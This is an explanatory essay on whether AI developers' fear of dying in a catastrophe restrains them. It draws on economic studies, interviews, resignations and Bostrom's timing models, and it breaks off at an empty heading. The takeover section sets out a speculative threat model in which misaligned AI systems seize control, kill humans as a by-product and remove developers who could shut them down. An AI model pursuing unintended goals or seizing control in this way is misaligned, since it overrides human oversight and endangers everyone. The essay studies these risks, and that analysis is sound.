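# Which AI catastrophes would harm the people who build AI, and whether that deters them

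## What is the shared-fate argument, and what would make it work?

The shared-fate argument is that the people who build advanced artificial intelligence will avoid causing a catastrophe with it because the catastrophe would harm them too. People usually make this argument in reply to a warning that AI could kill everybody or permanently take control away from humans. They ask why its makers would build something that kills them. Some of the makers do include themselves when they describe the worst case. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spoke in early 2023 of "lights-out for all of us". Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported the remark alongside a poll of 119 chief executives from many industries, 42% of whom thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years.

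If the argument is sound, the builders' fear of dying partly replaces the restraint that inspectors and courts impose on other industries. If it is sound only for some catastrophes, somebody else has to restrain the builders from risking the others.

A developer here is anyone who leads or works at a company building the most capable AI models, such as the chief executive, the head of research or an engineer who runs the training. The term excludes customers, investors and criminals who ask a chatbot for help with a virus. In several of the catastrophes people worry about, someone outside the company commits the final harmful act, using a tool the developer built or released.

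### The king who takes his own vaccine

A participant in an online forum made the argument through a story about a king whose people are dying of disease. The king wants to vaccinate all of them by a new method, and critics fear that the injections will kill everyone. He answers to nobody, but he takes the same vaccine as his subjects, so if he has got the chemistry wrong, he dies too.

This version is strong because no one has to enforce it. A company can quietly drop a safety pledge, and a chief executive can debate critics without changing course, but developers cannot opt out of a catastrophe that kills them. The motive also requires no concern for strangers, because the developers' own lives, their children and their colleagues are at risk, and they would not live to spend any fortune they made.

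Another participant in the exchange had a good answer. A medicine that killed everyone who took it within a week would not spread far. But if it killed ten years later, or harmed one patient in ten, and a neighbouring country offered the ruler a very good deal to adopt it, he might well persuade himself to accept. This reply accepts that the king wants to live but questions how certain and how soon the harm would be, which is where most of the argument's problems begin.

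Some of the fairest statements of the argument come from people who worry about AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) concedes that a severe enough failure would harm the decision-makers and the people they love. He observes that everyone involved in making a doomsday virus has a strong incentive to keep it from getting out. He also thinks this sets AI apart from climate change, where the harm to any one emitter is small and slow to arrive, whereas an AI developer might suffer the full harm soon.

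### Who has defended it

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made the argument most directly in *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), the transcript of an interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. His very rough guess was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even with no further effort from specialists in such risks. One of his reasons was that the institutions building AI would probably be careful, since extinction would be just as bad for them as for everyone else. When the interviewers pressed him on competition, he rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to hurt the other. With AI, he said, "if the destruction happens, that affects you too". He was a bit worried about a case where the United States and China both believed that the first to succeed would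 win everything, but even then he expected the prospect of extinction to make both of them noticeably less reckless.

Shah put more weight, though, on his expectation that AI would improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and researchers would find the cause and fix it. The wish to survive helps explain why they would bother with a proper fix instead of a patch. But that wish may not save developers who get no warning, and Shah's optimism depended on gradual improvement. He put the chance of doom at about 70%, maybe more, if a system went from below human level to far beyond any human within a week.

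Shah now heads the team for safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) at Google DeepMind, so he has seen from inside how the motive works. In December 2025 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he still considered catastrophic misalignment plausible, though not what he expected by default. His account of the company was more complicated than the one from 2019. He said that it does care about safety, and that it has long paid for a safety team it did not need to have. But a model like Gemini has to meet about a hundred requirements at once, a change made for safety can upset any of the others, and only a few such changes get through at a time. He suggested that outsiders would do best to treat the companies as "apathetic". This is a problem for the shared-fate argument, even coming from a sympathetic source, because people's wish to stay alive affects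 a model only if the company turns it into engineering changes, which compete with many other demands.

Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, two better-known sceptics about AI disaster, often appear on the same side. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a press event in Paris in 2023 that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it", according to Taylor. In a 2019 public argument with other researchers, preserved by a forum user as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he compared the fear of runaway AI to a fear of cars without brakes, and asked "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He made a similar comparison with aircraft in Time's interview *Yann LeCun*, saying it would have been stupid to build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests and fill it with a thousand passengers.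 Pinker, a psychologist, gave this advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer: "Don't build one." In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he found it absurd that people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI would be "so idiotic" as to hand it control of the universe untested.

LeCun and Pinker make related arguments that are easy to confuse with the shared-fate argument. Theirs rely on engineers being competent enough to test things and avoid what is obviously stupid, which doesn't require the engineers to be at risk themselves. An aircraft maker tests its jets because otherwise passengers would stop buying tickets, regulators would ground the fleet and the firm would go under. Those incentives would work even if its designers never flew. Pinker's best evidence is that rates of industrial, domestic and transport deaths have fallen by more than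 95% since their peaks, which he credits to governments and engineers who learned from accident statistics. That achievement depended on accidents that left plenty of people alive to learn from them.

In the 2019 debate, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered the stupidity point by noting that Facebook's engineers, who were not stupid, had given a hugely influential system the wrong objective, maximising clicks, and had to change it later. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, doubted that anyone could rule out a single person releasing a dangerous system, most likely out of greed for power.

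### Seven catastrophes

Shah, LeCun and Pinker were mostly discussing disasters in which everyone dies or no human remains in charge. People also fear other harms from AI, and how much these would affect developers themselves varies widely.

Human extinction is the death of every person, whether an AI system causes it or someone uses a weapon that AI helped make. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend gain control that humans cannot take back. People might survive a takeover but have no say in what happens next. An engineered pandemic is a worldwide outbreak of a pathogen that someone designed or produced with AI's help. A catastrophic cyberattack on infrastructure uses AI to knock out electricity, water, hospitals or payments over a wide area for long enough that people die.

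The remaining three are slower. Mass unemployment means that AI does so much work so cheaply that a large part of the population cannot find paid jobs, and the jobs do not come back. Concentration of power means that a small group, perhaps a government, a company or a few individuals, uses AI to gain control over everyone else that no election, court or rival can check. Degraded public information means that AI-made falsehood and manipulation are so common that citizens can no longer find out what is true or agree on it well enough to govern themselves. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, class joblessness and threats to political and social institutions as "structural risks", meaning harms that arise when a technology reshapes society, even without accident or misuse. A structural risk need not kill anyone,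 and a developer could live through it in good health.

### Four tests and a rule

Self-interest restrains a developer only if four conditions hold. The catastrophe must harm the developer. The developer must be unable to buy a way out, such as a bunker, a private doctor or a second passport. The developer must not stand to gain enough to make up for the harm. And holding back must lower the risk.

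A developer's survival stake is their life and health. Their wider stake is everything else they could lose, such as wealth, freedom, status and the company itself. Exposure is how badly a catastrophe would hurt the developer despite any protection they have. It is complete in an extinction and might be close to zero in mass unemployment.

The four tests fit into one inequality. The prospect of a catastrophe deters a selfish developer from taking a step, such as training a larger model or releasing one early, when

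*rise in probability × (own loss − own gain if the catastrophe happens) > private benefit of the step*

The own loss is what remains after protection, so a good bunker reduces it. The own gain covers only what the developer receives because the catastrophe happens, such as the market a company captures when its software replaces a profession, or the power that comes to whoever controls the strongest system. If that gain is larger than the loss, the bracket is negative, and the catastrophe gives the developer a reason to go ahead, however likely it is.

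The rise in probability is the chance of catastrophe if this developer takes the step, minus the chance if it holds back and everyone else carries on as they otherwise would. If rivals would build the same system anyway, the difference may be close to zero.

The right-hand side is whatever the step brings in, whether or not a catastrophe follows. Carlsmith's list of what might tempt people to deploy a system that is in fact dangerous includes money, power, prestige, the hope of curing diseases, the thrill of discovery, the need to keep up with a competitor and the wish to stop someone else from getting there first. His reasons against deploying it include fear for oneself and one's family, unsaleable products, legal and reputational consequences, and concern for other people. Survival is therefore one consideration among many. He adds that plenty of people have risked their lives for glory,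 for a cause or for science, so "someone would have to risk death" is poor evidence that a thing will never happen, particularly when the risk looks small and the prize large.

The inequality depends on the developer's own estimates, which may be wrong. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), takes up the shared-fate objection ("If everyone dies, they die too") and answers it partly with a list of inventors who harmed themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian who had built a working rocket car, rocket train and rocket plane by 1929, died the next year when one of his experimental engines blew up. His apprentice went on to develop better precautions. Engineers normally learn from accidents this way, but only if someone survives to do the learning. Valier's death shows that people can misjudge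 a risk even when their own lives are at stake, though a single anecdote doesn't tell us how often the fear of death keeps inventors careful.

### Complete exposure, tiny share

In a hypothetical case, a developer is considering a step that would earn him $100 million and add one percentage point to the chance of human extinction. He would pay $10 million to eliminate a 1% chance of dying, which implies that he values his life at $1 billion. He has no bunker, would gain nothing from extinction, and estimates the probability correctly.

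His expected loss is 1% of $1 billion, which is $10 million. The step pays ten times that. He goes ahead.

If each of the world's eight billion lives is valued at a modest $10 million, the total is $80 quadrillion, and 1% of that is $800 trillion. The step therefore costs the world eight million times what it earns the developer. His exposure is complete, since extinction would kill him too, but his share of the harm, meaning the part of the total cost that falls on him, is only about one part in 80 million. Even that share is inflated, because the example values his life at a hundred times anyone else's.

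The shared-fate argument relies on AI developers being exposed to the harm themselves. For that exposure to make them as cautious as other people would want, they would also have to bear a large share of the harm. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to incur it an externality, and a danger can create one even when the decider faces it too. Askell and colleagues use the example of faulty car brakes, which endanger the driver and also pedestrians who never bought the car. Extinction would likewise harm everyone else alive as well as the developers.

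The developer stops if the step adds more than ten percentage points of risk, or if he values his life above $10 billion. If he has a partner and two children and values each of their lives as highly as his own, the expected loss rises to $40 million, still well short of the $100 million. This calculation assumes that he trades money against survival at a constant rate, which is acceptable for a 1% risk but not for a 60% risk, when he would probably not live to enjoy the money. Large, obvious risks would therefore deter him more than the rule implies, just as the king in the story would throw away a plainly lethal vaccine, so the main concern is small risks.

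A gap like this may lie behind the 2019 argument between LeCun and Russell. Summing it up, Bengio wondered whether LeCun and his co-author Tony Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem while Russell was not. On the invented figures, the remaining 0.1% costs the developer $1 million and humanity $80 trillion, so whether 99.9% sounds reassuring depends a good deal on whose loss one is considering.

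### Disliking extinction and risking it anyway

The argument so far assumes an entirely selfish developer. In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace extends the point to people who are not entirely selfish. She gives two reasons why someone might strongly dislike the idea of human extinction and still do something that makes it more likely. The first is the externality. A person may expect to lose little by running the risk compared with what they gain, even if they care unusually much about humanity's future. The second is coordination. If a person believes that others will take the same action anyway, abstaining does little to reduce the risk, so people who would never have deployed a dangerous system as the sole decision-maker now have a reason to.

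Her main example is someone who must choose between deploying the largest model yet built and trying to call the project off. This person believes that at some size a model will threaten humanity's existence, has little idea what size, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is dangerous. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career, so a 1% chance of losing that future matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career's value. Calling off the project would badly damage their career, which they consider a greater loss, so they deploy the model.

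The same reasoning applies equally to the next model, if it also carries a 1% chance of disaster, and to the one after that. After about 69 such decisions, each accepting only a 1% risk, the chance that one of them has triggered the disaster is about 50%. Carlsmith similarly observes that small risks add up across companies and over time, though no individual choice raises the danger by much.

In theory, it would take very little altruism to stop the developer in the invented example. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. He already counts $10 million for himself, so he needs another $90 million of concern, which means valuing each stranger's life at about $1.13. Almost anyone would say they value a stranger's life at more than that, but people do not seem to add strangers up this way. Grace points out on her AI Impacts page that the well-off seldom give away much of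 their money, even though it would do more good in poorer hands. The career-minded developer she describes has clearly not multiplied the value of one stranger's life by eight billion. If developers did, they would hold back out of concern for others, and the risk to their own lives would add almost nothing to the deterrent.

Grace expects choices like these to be common if advanced AI threatens extinction. People discount benefits to future strangers, and many say humanity's long-run survival doesn't matter to them for its own sake. AI systems may also serve their owners well for years before the damage shows. She imagines one that mines coal very profitably and later gains the resources to mine destructive amounts. In 2022 she also thought that in a large class of scenarios, the disaster would come decades after the decisions that caused it.

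The shared-fate argument assumes only that developers care about themselves and perhaps their families, so indifference to posterity doesn't weaken it. A long delay before the disaster does, because developers may not live to see it. A sixty-year-old founder has little of their own survival at stake in a disaster forty years away, however large, but all of it at stake in one five years away.

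## Do people take fewer risks with others when they share the danger?

The shared-fate argument assumes that people in charge of something dangerous handle it more carefully when it could hurt them too. Nobody can test this with human extinction, but economists have tested a similar claim using members of Congress voting on conscription and chief executives whose factories pollute the places they grew up in. Both groups behaved differently when the harm was closer to them, though probably by less than the argument's defenders would hope.

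### Parents voting on the draft

In *No Kin in the Game* (2017), McGuirk, Hilger and Miller studied the US Congress during the world wars, Korea and Vietnam. They collected 248 roll-call votes on conscription from 1917 to 1974, and for 140 of them could tell which side favoured the draft from newspaper reports published the week of the debate. They also traced the children of 2,287 legislators, mostly through census records and obituaries.

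The main comparison is between legislators with a draft-age son and legislators with a daughter of the same age. Chance decides whether a child is a boy or a girl, so the two groups should otherwise vote alike. Those with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, against an average of 58%. That is a large effect for Congress, about the same size as the one associated with belonging to the president's party.

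The two groups didn't differ on votes that had nothing to do with the draft, which suggests that having sons doesn't simply make people warier of war. The age limits also changed from bill to bill, so the same legislator could have a son inside them for one vote and outside them for another. McGuirk and colleagues found a similar gap when they followed individual legislators over time. When a legislator's youngest son passed the upper age limit, support for conscription rose by about 12.5 points within a year.

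Many of these legislators seem to have stopped opposing conscription once their own sons were safe, which suggests that they had mainly been protecting their families. If having a son at risk had taught them what conscription does to families in general, they should have gone on opposing it. AI developers who are cautious for the same reason would probably stop being cautious if they had a good bunker or believed the disaster was decades away.

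Legislators responded to the danger to their sons even though, by the inequality in the previous section, they had almost nothing at stake in any one vote. A man registered for the draft had only about a 0.2% chance of dying in battle, and a single vote rarely decides a bill, so voting no would hardly have changed a son's chances. This part of the result favors the shared-fate argument. Maybe parents just find it hard to vote for something that could kill their child. Some AI developers may feel the same about a step that could kill everyone, even if they expect a rival to take it.

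Still, legislators with a draft-age son backed conscription in most of their votes (56%, compared with 63% for those who had only a draft-age daughter). McGuirk and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if every legislator had had a draft-age son. Of the 88 votes that produced a majority for conscription, 30 would have gone the other way, including a 1970 Senate vote on effectively ending the draft, and the other 58 would have stood. This estimate is the closest any of these studies comes to a danger shared by all the decision-makers, but it is extrapolated from a minority of legislators, most of whose children were going to survive the wars.

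The danger was also to the legislator's son, not the legislator, and it isn't clear how that affects the result. Many parents would rather risk their own life than their child's, so the study may overstate how much people respond to a threat to themselves. But human extinction would kill AI developers' children too.

Opposing the draft was not always the wiser vote, since some of these bills raised the army that fought Hitler. In the First World War, when conscription was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election, which suggests that their voters wanted them to vote differently. A personal stake makes people give more weight to their own loss. That improves a decision if they were neglecting a loss the public would share, as with extinction, but it can also lead them to protect their family at the public's expense.

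### Cleaner plants in the boss's hometown

Unlike a legislator, who has one vote among hundreds, a chief executive can order a factory to clean up. *CEO Hometown Preference in Corporate Environmental Policies* (Li, Xu and Zhu, 2025) compared plants within the same company, using the reports that American plants must file on their releases of toxic chemicals. It found that plants near the chief executive's hometown polluted about 30% less. The companies paid to create less waste at these plants and to manage more of what they did create.

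Pressure from regulators could also explain this pattern. A company under pressure in California might clean up its plants there and also appoint a Californian chief executive with useful political connections. An earlier draft of the study, *CEO Hometown Favoritism in Corporate Environmental Policies*, helps to rule this out by looking at changes of chief executive. When someone from another state takes over, the plants and their regulators stay the same, and only the distance to the chief executive's hometown changes. In the draft, pollution for a given scale of production rose by about 51% at plants in the departing executive's home state, relative to similar plants in the same company, and fell at plants in the new executive's home state. A company might hire a local person to clean up a site, but it seems unlikely to replace its chief executive in order to pollute the old one's hometown.

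The effects are less symmetrical in the published version's online appendix. Among plants that employed only a small share of the company's workers, emissions fell by about a third when a local took charge. They rose by less than a fifth when a local left, and that rise was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that a boss's attachment reduces a plant's emissions is therefore stronger than the evidence that losing the boss raises them again.

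Chief executives could have been moving the pollution to other towns. Li and colleagues checked for this and found no increase at the companies' other plants. *Not in my backyard* (Andrikogiannopoulou, Ventouri and Yonker, 2025), a second study based on executives' birthplaces, also found lower emissions close to home, with no sign that firms had shifted pollution elsewhere or shrunk the local operation. The executives' personal motive therefore seems to have reduced pollution for some people without, as far as these researchers can tell, increasing it for others.

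But the other towns didn't get the same treatment. Edgar Woolard, who came from North Carolina, ran the chemical company DuPont from 1989 to 1995 and called himself its "Chief Environmentalist". Between 1989 and 1996, releases fell by 32% at DuPont's plants in North Carolina and by 20% at its plants elsewhere. This is only one example, and the North Carolina plants started out dirtier, so their releases may have been easier to cut. In the earlier draft, though, the hometown effect was strongest in companies with poor environmental records overall, so their bosses evidently knew how to reduce pollution and were choosing where to do it.

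Chief executives often don't live in their hometowns. Someone who left North Carolina at eighteen isn't protecting their own lungs by cleaning up a plant there. They are more likely to be acting out of affection, or a wish to be well thought of by people they know. Plants in the headquarters state, where the chief executive presumably spends more time, released more pollution than the company's other plants. If self-protection were the main motive, we might expect them to release less.

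Li and colleagues think neighbouring plants explain the difference. A plant in a chief executive's home county has, on average, four other plants within 20 miles, while a plant near headquarters has ten. After allowing for this, they found fairly weak evidence that executives also cut emissions around headquarters if no other polluters were nearby. The cuts got smaller as the number of neighbouring plants went up. Cleaning up one plant out of eleven does little for the air, so there is less reason to pay for it. The last of the previous section's four tests was whether holding back lowers the risk, and these data suggest that it matters to real executives. A company building advanced AI alongside several rivals is more like a plant with many neighbours than one with few.

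Financial incentives also weakened the effect. Pollution control came partly at shareholders' expense, and in the earlier draft the hometown advantage was larger at companies where shareholders had less control over management. A 2003 tax cut made dividends more valuable to shareholders. At companies whose chief executive held a lot of stock, hometown plants then became dirtier relative to the company's other plants. These executives were presumably as fond of their hometowns as before, but favouring them now cost more. Many AI developers own shares in their companies, and holding back could cost them far more.

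### Moving away from the danger

People can also deal with a danger by leaving. In *Toxic Emissions and Executive Departures*, Levine, Lin and Wang (2023) followed the careers of executives at about 1,500 large American companies from 2000 to 2014. When a plant that emits toxic chemicals opened near their offices, the share of executives who left each year rose from about 12% to 16%. Executives of the same companies who worked elsewhere did not leave at a higher rate, and the opening of a non-toxic plant had no such effect.

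The people who left moved to companies in cleaner places and accepted lower pay to do it. Those whose skills were easy to use in another firm or industry were the most likely to go. The people who left took the threat to their health seriously enough to give up income, which fits the shared-fate argument's view of human nature. But their leaving did nothing to reduce the plant's emissions, and people who couldn't find a good job elsewhere kept breathing them.

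The executives in the study worked for neighbouring companies, not for the polluter, and had no authority over the plant, so leaving may have been the only thing they could do quickly. Their departures therefore don't show that executives would rather leave than fix a problem. Someone who runs an AI company has more options. An employee with little say over what the company builds is closer to the executives in the study, and some AI staff have resigned over risk, although resigning would not protect them from human extinction.

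When people can buy safety for themselves, a strong wish to survive may lead them to spend a lot on protecting themselves and do very little to prevent the danger.

### Who gets hurt, and who decides

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow divided the victims of accidents in dangerous industries into four classes, which Piccard (2011) summarizes for a university course in *Book Review*. First-party victims are the people operating the system, such as a ship's crew, and others who work on the site. Second-party victims use the system or deal with it without controlling it, like passengers or a driver delivering chemicals. Third-party victims are bystanders. Fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations, who get none of the benefits and may bear much of the damage.

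The owners and senior managers who decide what to build and where may not belong to any of these classes. Perrow's account of Seveso, which a reader copied out in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), gives an example. He writes that the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche knew that making a certain pesticide produced dioxin, which is highly toxic, and would not allow production in Switzerland, so it had the work done in northern Italy. When the reactor there exploded, a safety device protected the plant by sending the poison up a stack, and it drifted over the neighbouring community. Perrow may be wrong about the motive, since companies also put factories abroad for other reasons, such as wages, but the people at headquarters were still far from the dioxin.

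An AI developer in an extinction would be a first-party victim, like a captain in a shipwreck, and captains still take risks. Perrow describes an experienced, meticulous captain who was bringing the tanker Torrey Canyon to Wales and had to catch a high tide or wait five days for the next. He took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands at full speed to save about six hours. He met fishing boats, turned too late and hit the rocks, spilling 100,000 tons of oil. He can't have thought he was likely to wreck the ship, but with a deadline to meet he accepted a somewhat higher chance of it, even though he was aboard.

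Comparing aviation with shipping suggests that sharing a danger makes a technology safer only if some of the people in danger have the power to change it. Legislators and company directors fly often, but few of them crew oil tankers. American aviation has had a confidential system for reporting incidents and near-accidents since 1975. Perrow counted more than 4,000 reports a year and wished that shipping and nuclear power had something similar. Sailors surely had as much reason as pilots to want such a system. The aviation system followed a 1974 crash caused partly by a confusing map, a hazard that another airline's internal programme had already warned its own pilots about. AI developers would be among the victims of an extinction and have the power to change the technology, but they couldn't learn from the disaster afterwards, as aviation did from the crash.

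Powerful people may also stop expecting the disaster. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry, Perrow points out that many things have to go wrong together before an accident kills thousands. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, in India, killed at least 4,000 people by his figures. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but each time some condition was missing, such as a wind blowing towards people or a large population nearby. Perrow suggests that elites may go on building risky systems in important part because it is hard to kill large numbers of people at once. An AI developer who has released a dozen powerful models without a catastrophe could likewise be reassured by that record and have little fear of releasing the next one.

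## Would extinction or an AI takeover deter the people who could cause it?

Extinction would kill every developer, but their exposure to a misaligned takeover is harder to judge, because some people might survive it.

### Who would survive a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), guesses that a misaligned takeover would, on average, kill about half of the people alive at the time. He puts the chance that nobody survives such a takeover at around 25%. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, said he thought the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths was closer to 50% than to 99%.

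Greenblatt thinks AI systems that held all the power and cared nothing for humans would kill them as a by-product of industry, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for energy and materials. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay the systems' expansion by less than a month and use under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a faint preference for keeping humans alive might be enough, and he considers it about 85% likely that the systems would have one. Many people could still die during the takeover if killing them made it easier. One reader replied that he couldn't put the chance of even slight concern above 10–15%, which would make extinction far more likely. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

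It is unclear whether developers would fare better than other people in a takeover. Greenblatt mentions that AI systems might hold back from killing to keep human allies for a while, and people who control data centres could be useful allies. But developers would also know better than anyone how to shut the system down or build a rival, which is a reason to get rid of them early. Even a developer who survived would have lost the company.

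If developers are as likely as the average person to die in a takeover, they have about half as much to lose from a takeover as from an extinction, counting only their own survival. For the man in the earlier example, who valued his life at $1 billion, one extra percentage point of takeover risk means an expected loss of $5 million, compared with $10 million for extinction. Both are small next to the $100 million he was going to earn.

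### What a bunker could do

Two leading developers have talked about taking shelter. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur he could fly to. But at a Wall Street Journal event in 2023 he said none of this would help if advanced AI went wrong. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told new researchers in 2023 that the company would definitely build a bunker before releasing AI as capable as humans. He seems to have worried that governments would want the technology badly enough to threaten the scientists.

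A bunker might protect its owner from other people or from a disease. It might also help during a failed AI takeover, which Greenblatt expects could kill many people too. Against a successful takeover, a bunker looks almost useless. The AI would control everything outside and could search for the owner indefinitely, and if it had boiled the oceans, the owner could never come out. Greenblatt does describe a shelter that works, in which the AI systems themselves keep humans alive while destroying the biosphere, but developers couldn't buy their way into it.

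The shared-fate argument passes the second of the four tests here, because developers could not buy a way out of extinction or an AI takeover. It could still fail for another reason.

### How likely developers think it is

A developer who thinks the danger is negligible won't be deterred by it. LeCun, who now runs his own company, says doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The same article reports that Elon Musk puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20% and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts it at 10–25%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", as quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*. Some of these people mean extinction when they talk about doom, while others include the collapse of civilisation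 or a permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, says that anyone giving such estimates is reporting a gut feeling.

Staff have been saying similar things. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two of his former colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He said the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable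 than any person. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on how humans can supervise such systems, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

At ordinary death rates, someone in their early twenties in a rich country has about a 0.7% chance of dying within ten years. If Hubinger's 10% estimate is right, AI is a far bigger threat to the lives of his younger colleagues than all other causes combined.

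Coxon's fear led him to leave Anthropic and give up his shares there. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before any of them vested, though he kept his shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels resigned from Google DeepMind the same month over the pace and risks of AI development, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left saying that the company's "culture is broken", according to Milmo (2026) in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*. These departures lower the risk only if the publicity leads somebody else to act.

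Hubinger holds much the same view of the danger as Coxon but stayed, as most of their colleagues seem to have done. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and points out that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. Marks reports that the people in charge are more worried than others, whereas we would expect them to be the least worried if people built AI mainly because they thought it safe.

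The probabilities people state may not reflect what they really expect. Critics told Axios that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would suit them. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, more charitably, that many developers accept the arguments in the abstract without ever picturing themselves and their friends dead. They point out that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, and would never accept 10%. The prospect of dying can only restrain people who feel the risk they have stated, and it is hard to tell from outside whether they do.

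The figures also estimate the total risk, while the inequality in the first section depends on how much risk one developer's own step adds. Hubinger could believe the risk is 10% and also that his work reduces it, or that rivals would build the same thing without him. A developer could also take the number seriously and carry on because they think the risk is worth taking.

### A gamble against old age

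The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI, analyses that gamble in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people alive now and leaves future generations for another paper. All of these people will die, most within a few decades, but a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted might cure ageing. He therefore compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who can risk an operation that might kill them today or wait until the disease kills them. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

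In his simplest model the world either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If it succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and dividing one by that rate gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

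*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

Forty years is just under 3% of 1,400, so someone who only wanted to maximize their life expectancy should take the gamble at any risk of death below 97%.

Here, developers' wish to live is also a reason to go ahead, which is a problem for the shared-fate argument that this wish would hold them back. In the earlier inequality, life now appears on both sides, as the loss if things go wrong and as part of the private benefit if they go right.

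Few people would take a 97% risk of dying this year for any prize, and the figure assumes that a year of life in 3200 is worth as much as next year. Bostrom then adds a discount rate, which makes each future year count slightly less than the one before it. He also lets extra years lose value as a life gets longer, using a figure from health economics at which a life 35 times as long is only about 14 times as good. On that scale, a person would accept at most a 40% risk of death for a chance to double their remaining years, compared with 50% if every year counted equally. The break-even points below come from putting such assumptions into his formulas.

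| Life expectancy after success | How later years count | Break-even chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | equally | 97% |
| 1,400 years | extra years lose value as life lengthens | 93% |
| 1,400 years | discounted at 1.5% a year | 61% |
| 1,400 years | discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 60 years | equally | 33% |
| 60 years | discounted at 3% a year | 15% |

The last row describes someone who expects AI to add twenty years to their life instead of thirteen centuries, and who discounts the future at an ordinary rate. Their limit is 15%, which is within the range Amodei gives for the probability of a catastrophe. So whether a selfish developer should find the gamble attractive depends heavily on how much life extension they expect, and nobody has good evidence about that. The limits would be higher if AI also made life better. If life after success were twice as good, the 44% limit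 would rise to 72%.

The break-even point also depends on age. At a 3% discount rate and with a potential 1,400 years of life, someone with 20 years left breaks even at about 62%, and someone with 50 years left at about 39%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. Most AI developers are young, healthy and well paid, so by his reasoning they should be more cautious than the average person. But he notes that people who take part in a successful launch could get an unusual share of the profit and glory.

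### Waiting for a safer launch

People could delay the technology rather than build it now or never. Bostrom's next model includes this option. Waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer, but more people die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

If the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year of research lowers the risk by about five percentage points. An average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, so waiting is worth it. After a little over nine years, the risk is about 19%, and another year would lower it by less than two points. That no longer makes up for the people who would die before the launch, so this is the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula. With a 3% discount rate, the best wait is about eleven years and the risk at launch is about 15%.

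If the risk starts at 20% and nobody discounts the future, the best wait is only eight months. If research removes just 1% of the risk each year, the formula favors launching immediately at any starting risk below about 69%, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Developers who came to believe that safety research was making little progress could therefore become less patient out of a selfish wish for a long life, which should worry anyone relying on their self-preservation.

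Bostrom thinks research would speed up sharply once researchers had the finished system to test, then slow down as they used up the easier ideas. If so, the best plan is usually to reach the capability quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before full deployment. Self-interest alone would therefore justify a good deal of caution. But he also says the front-runner's current lead over its competitors is only a few months, so a company might not be able to take even the pause that would be best for its own staff.

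### Growth against extinction

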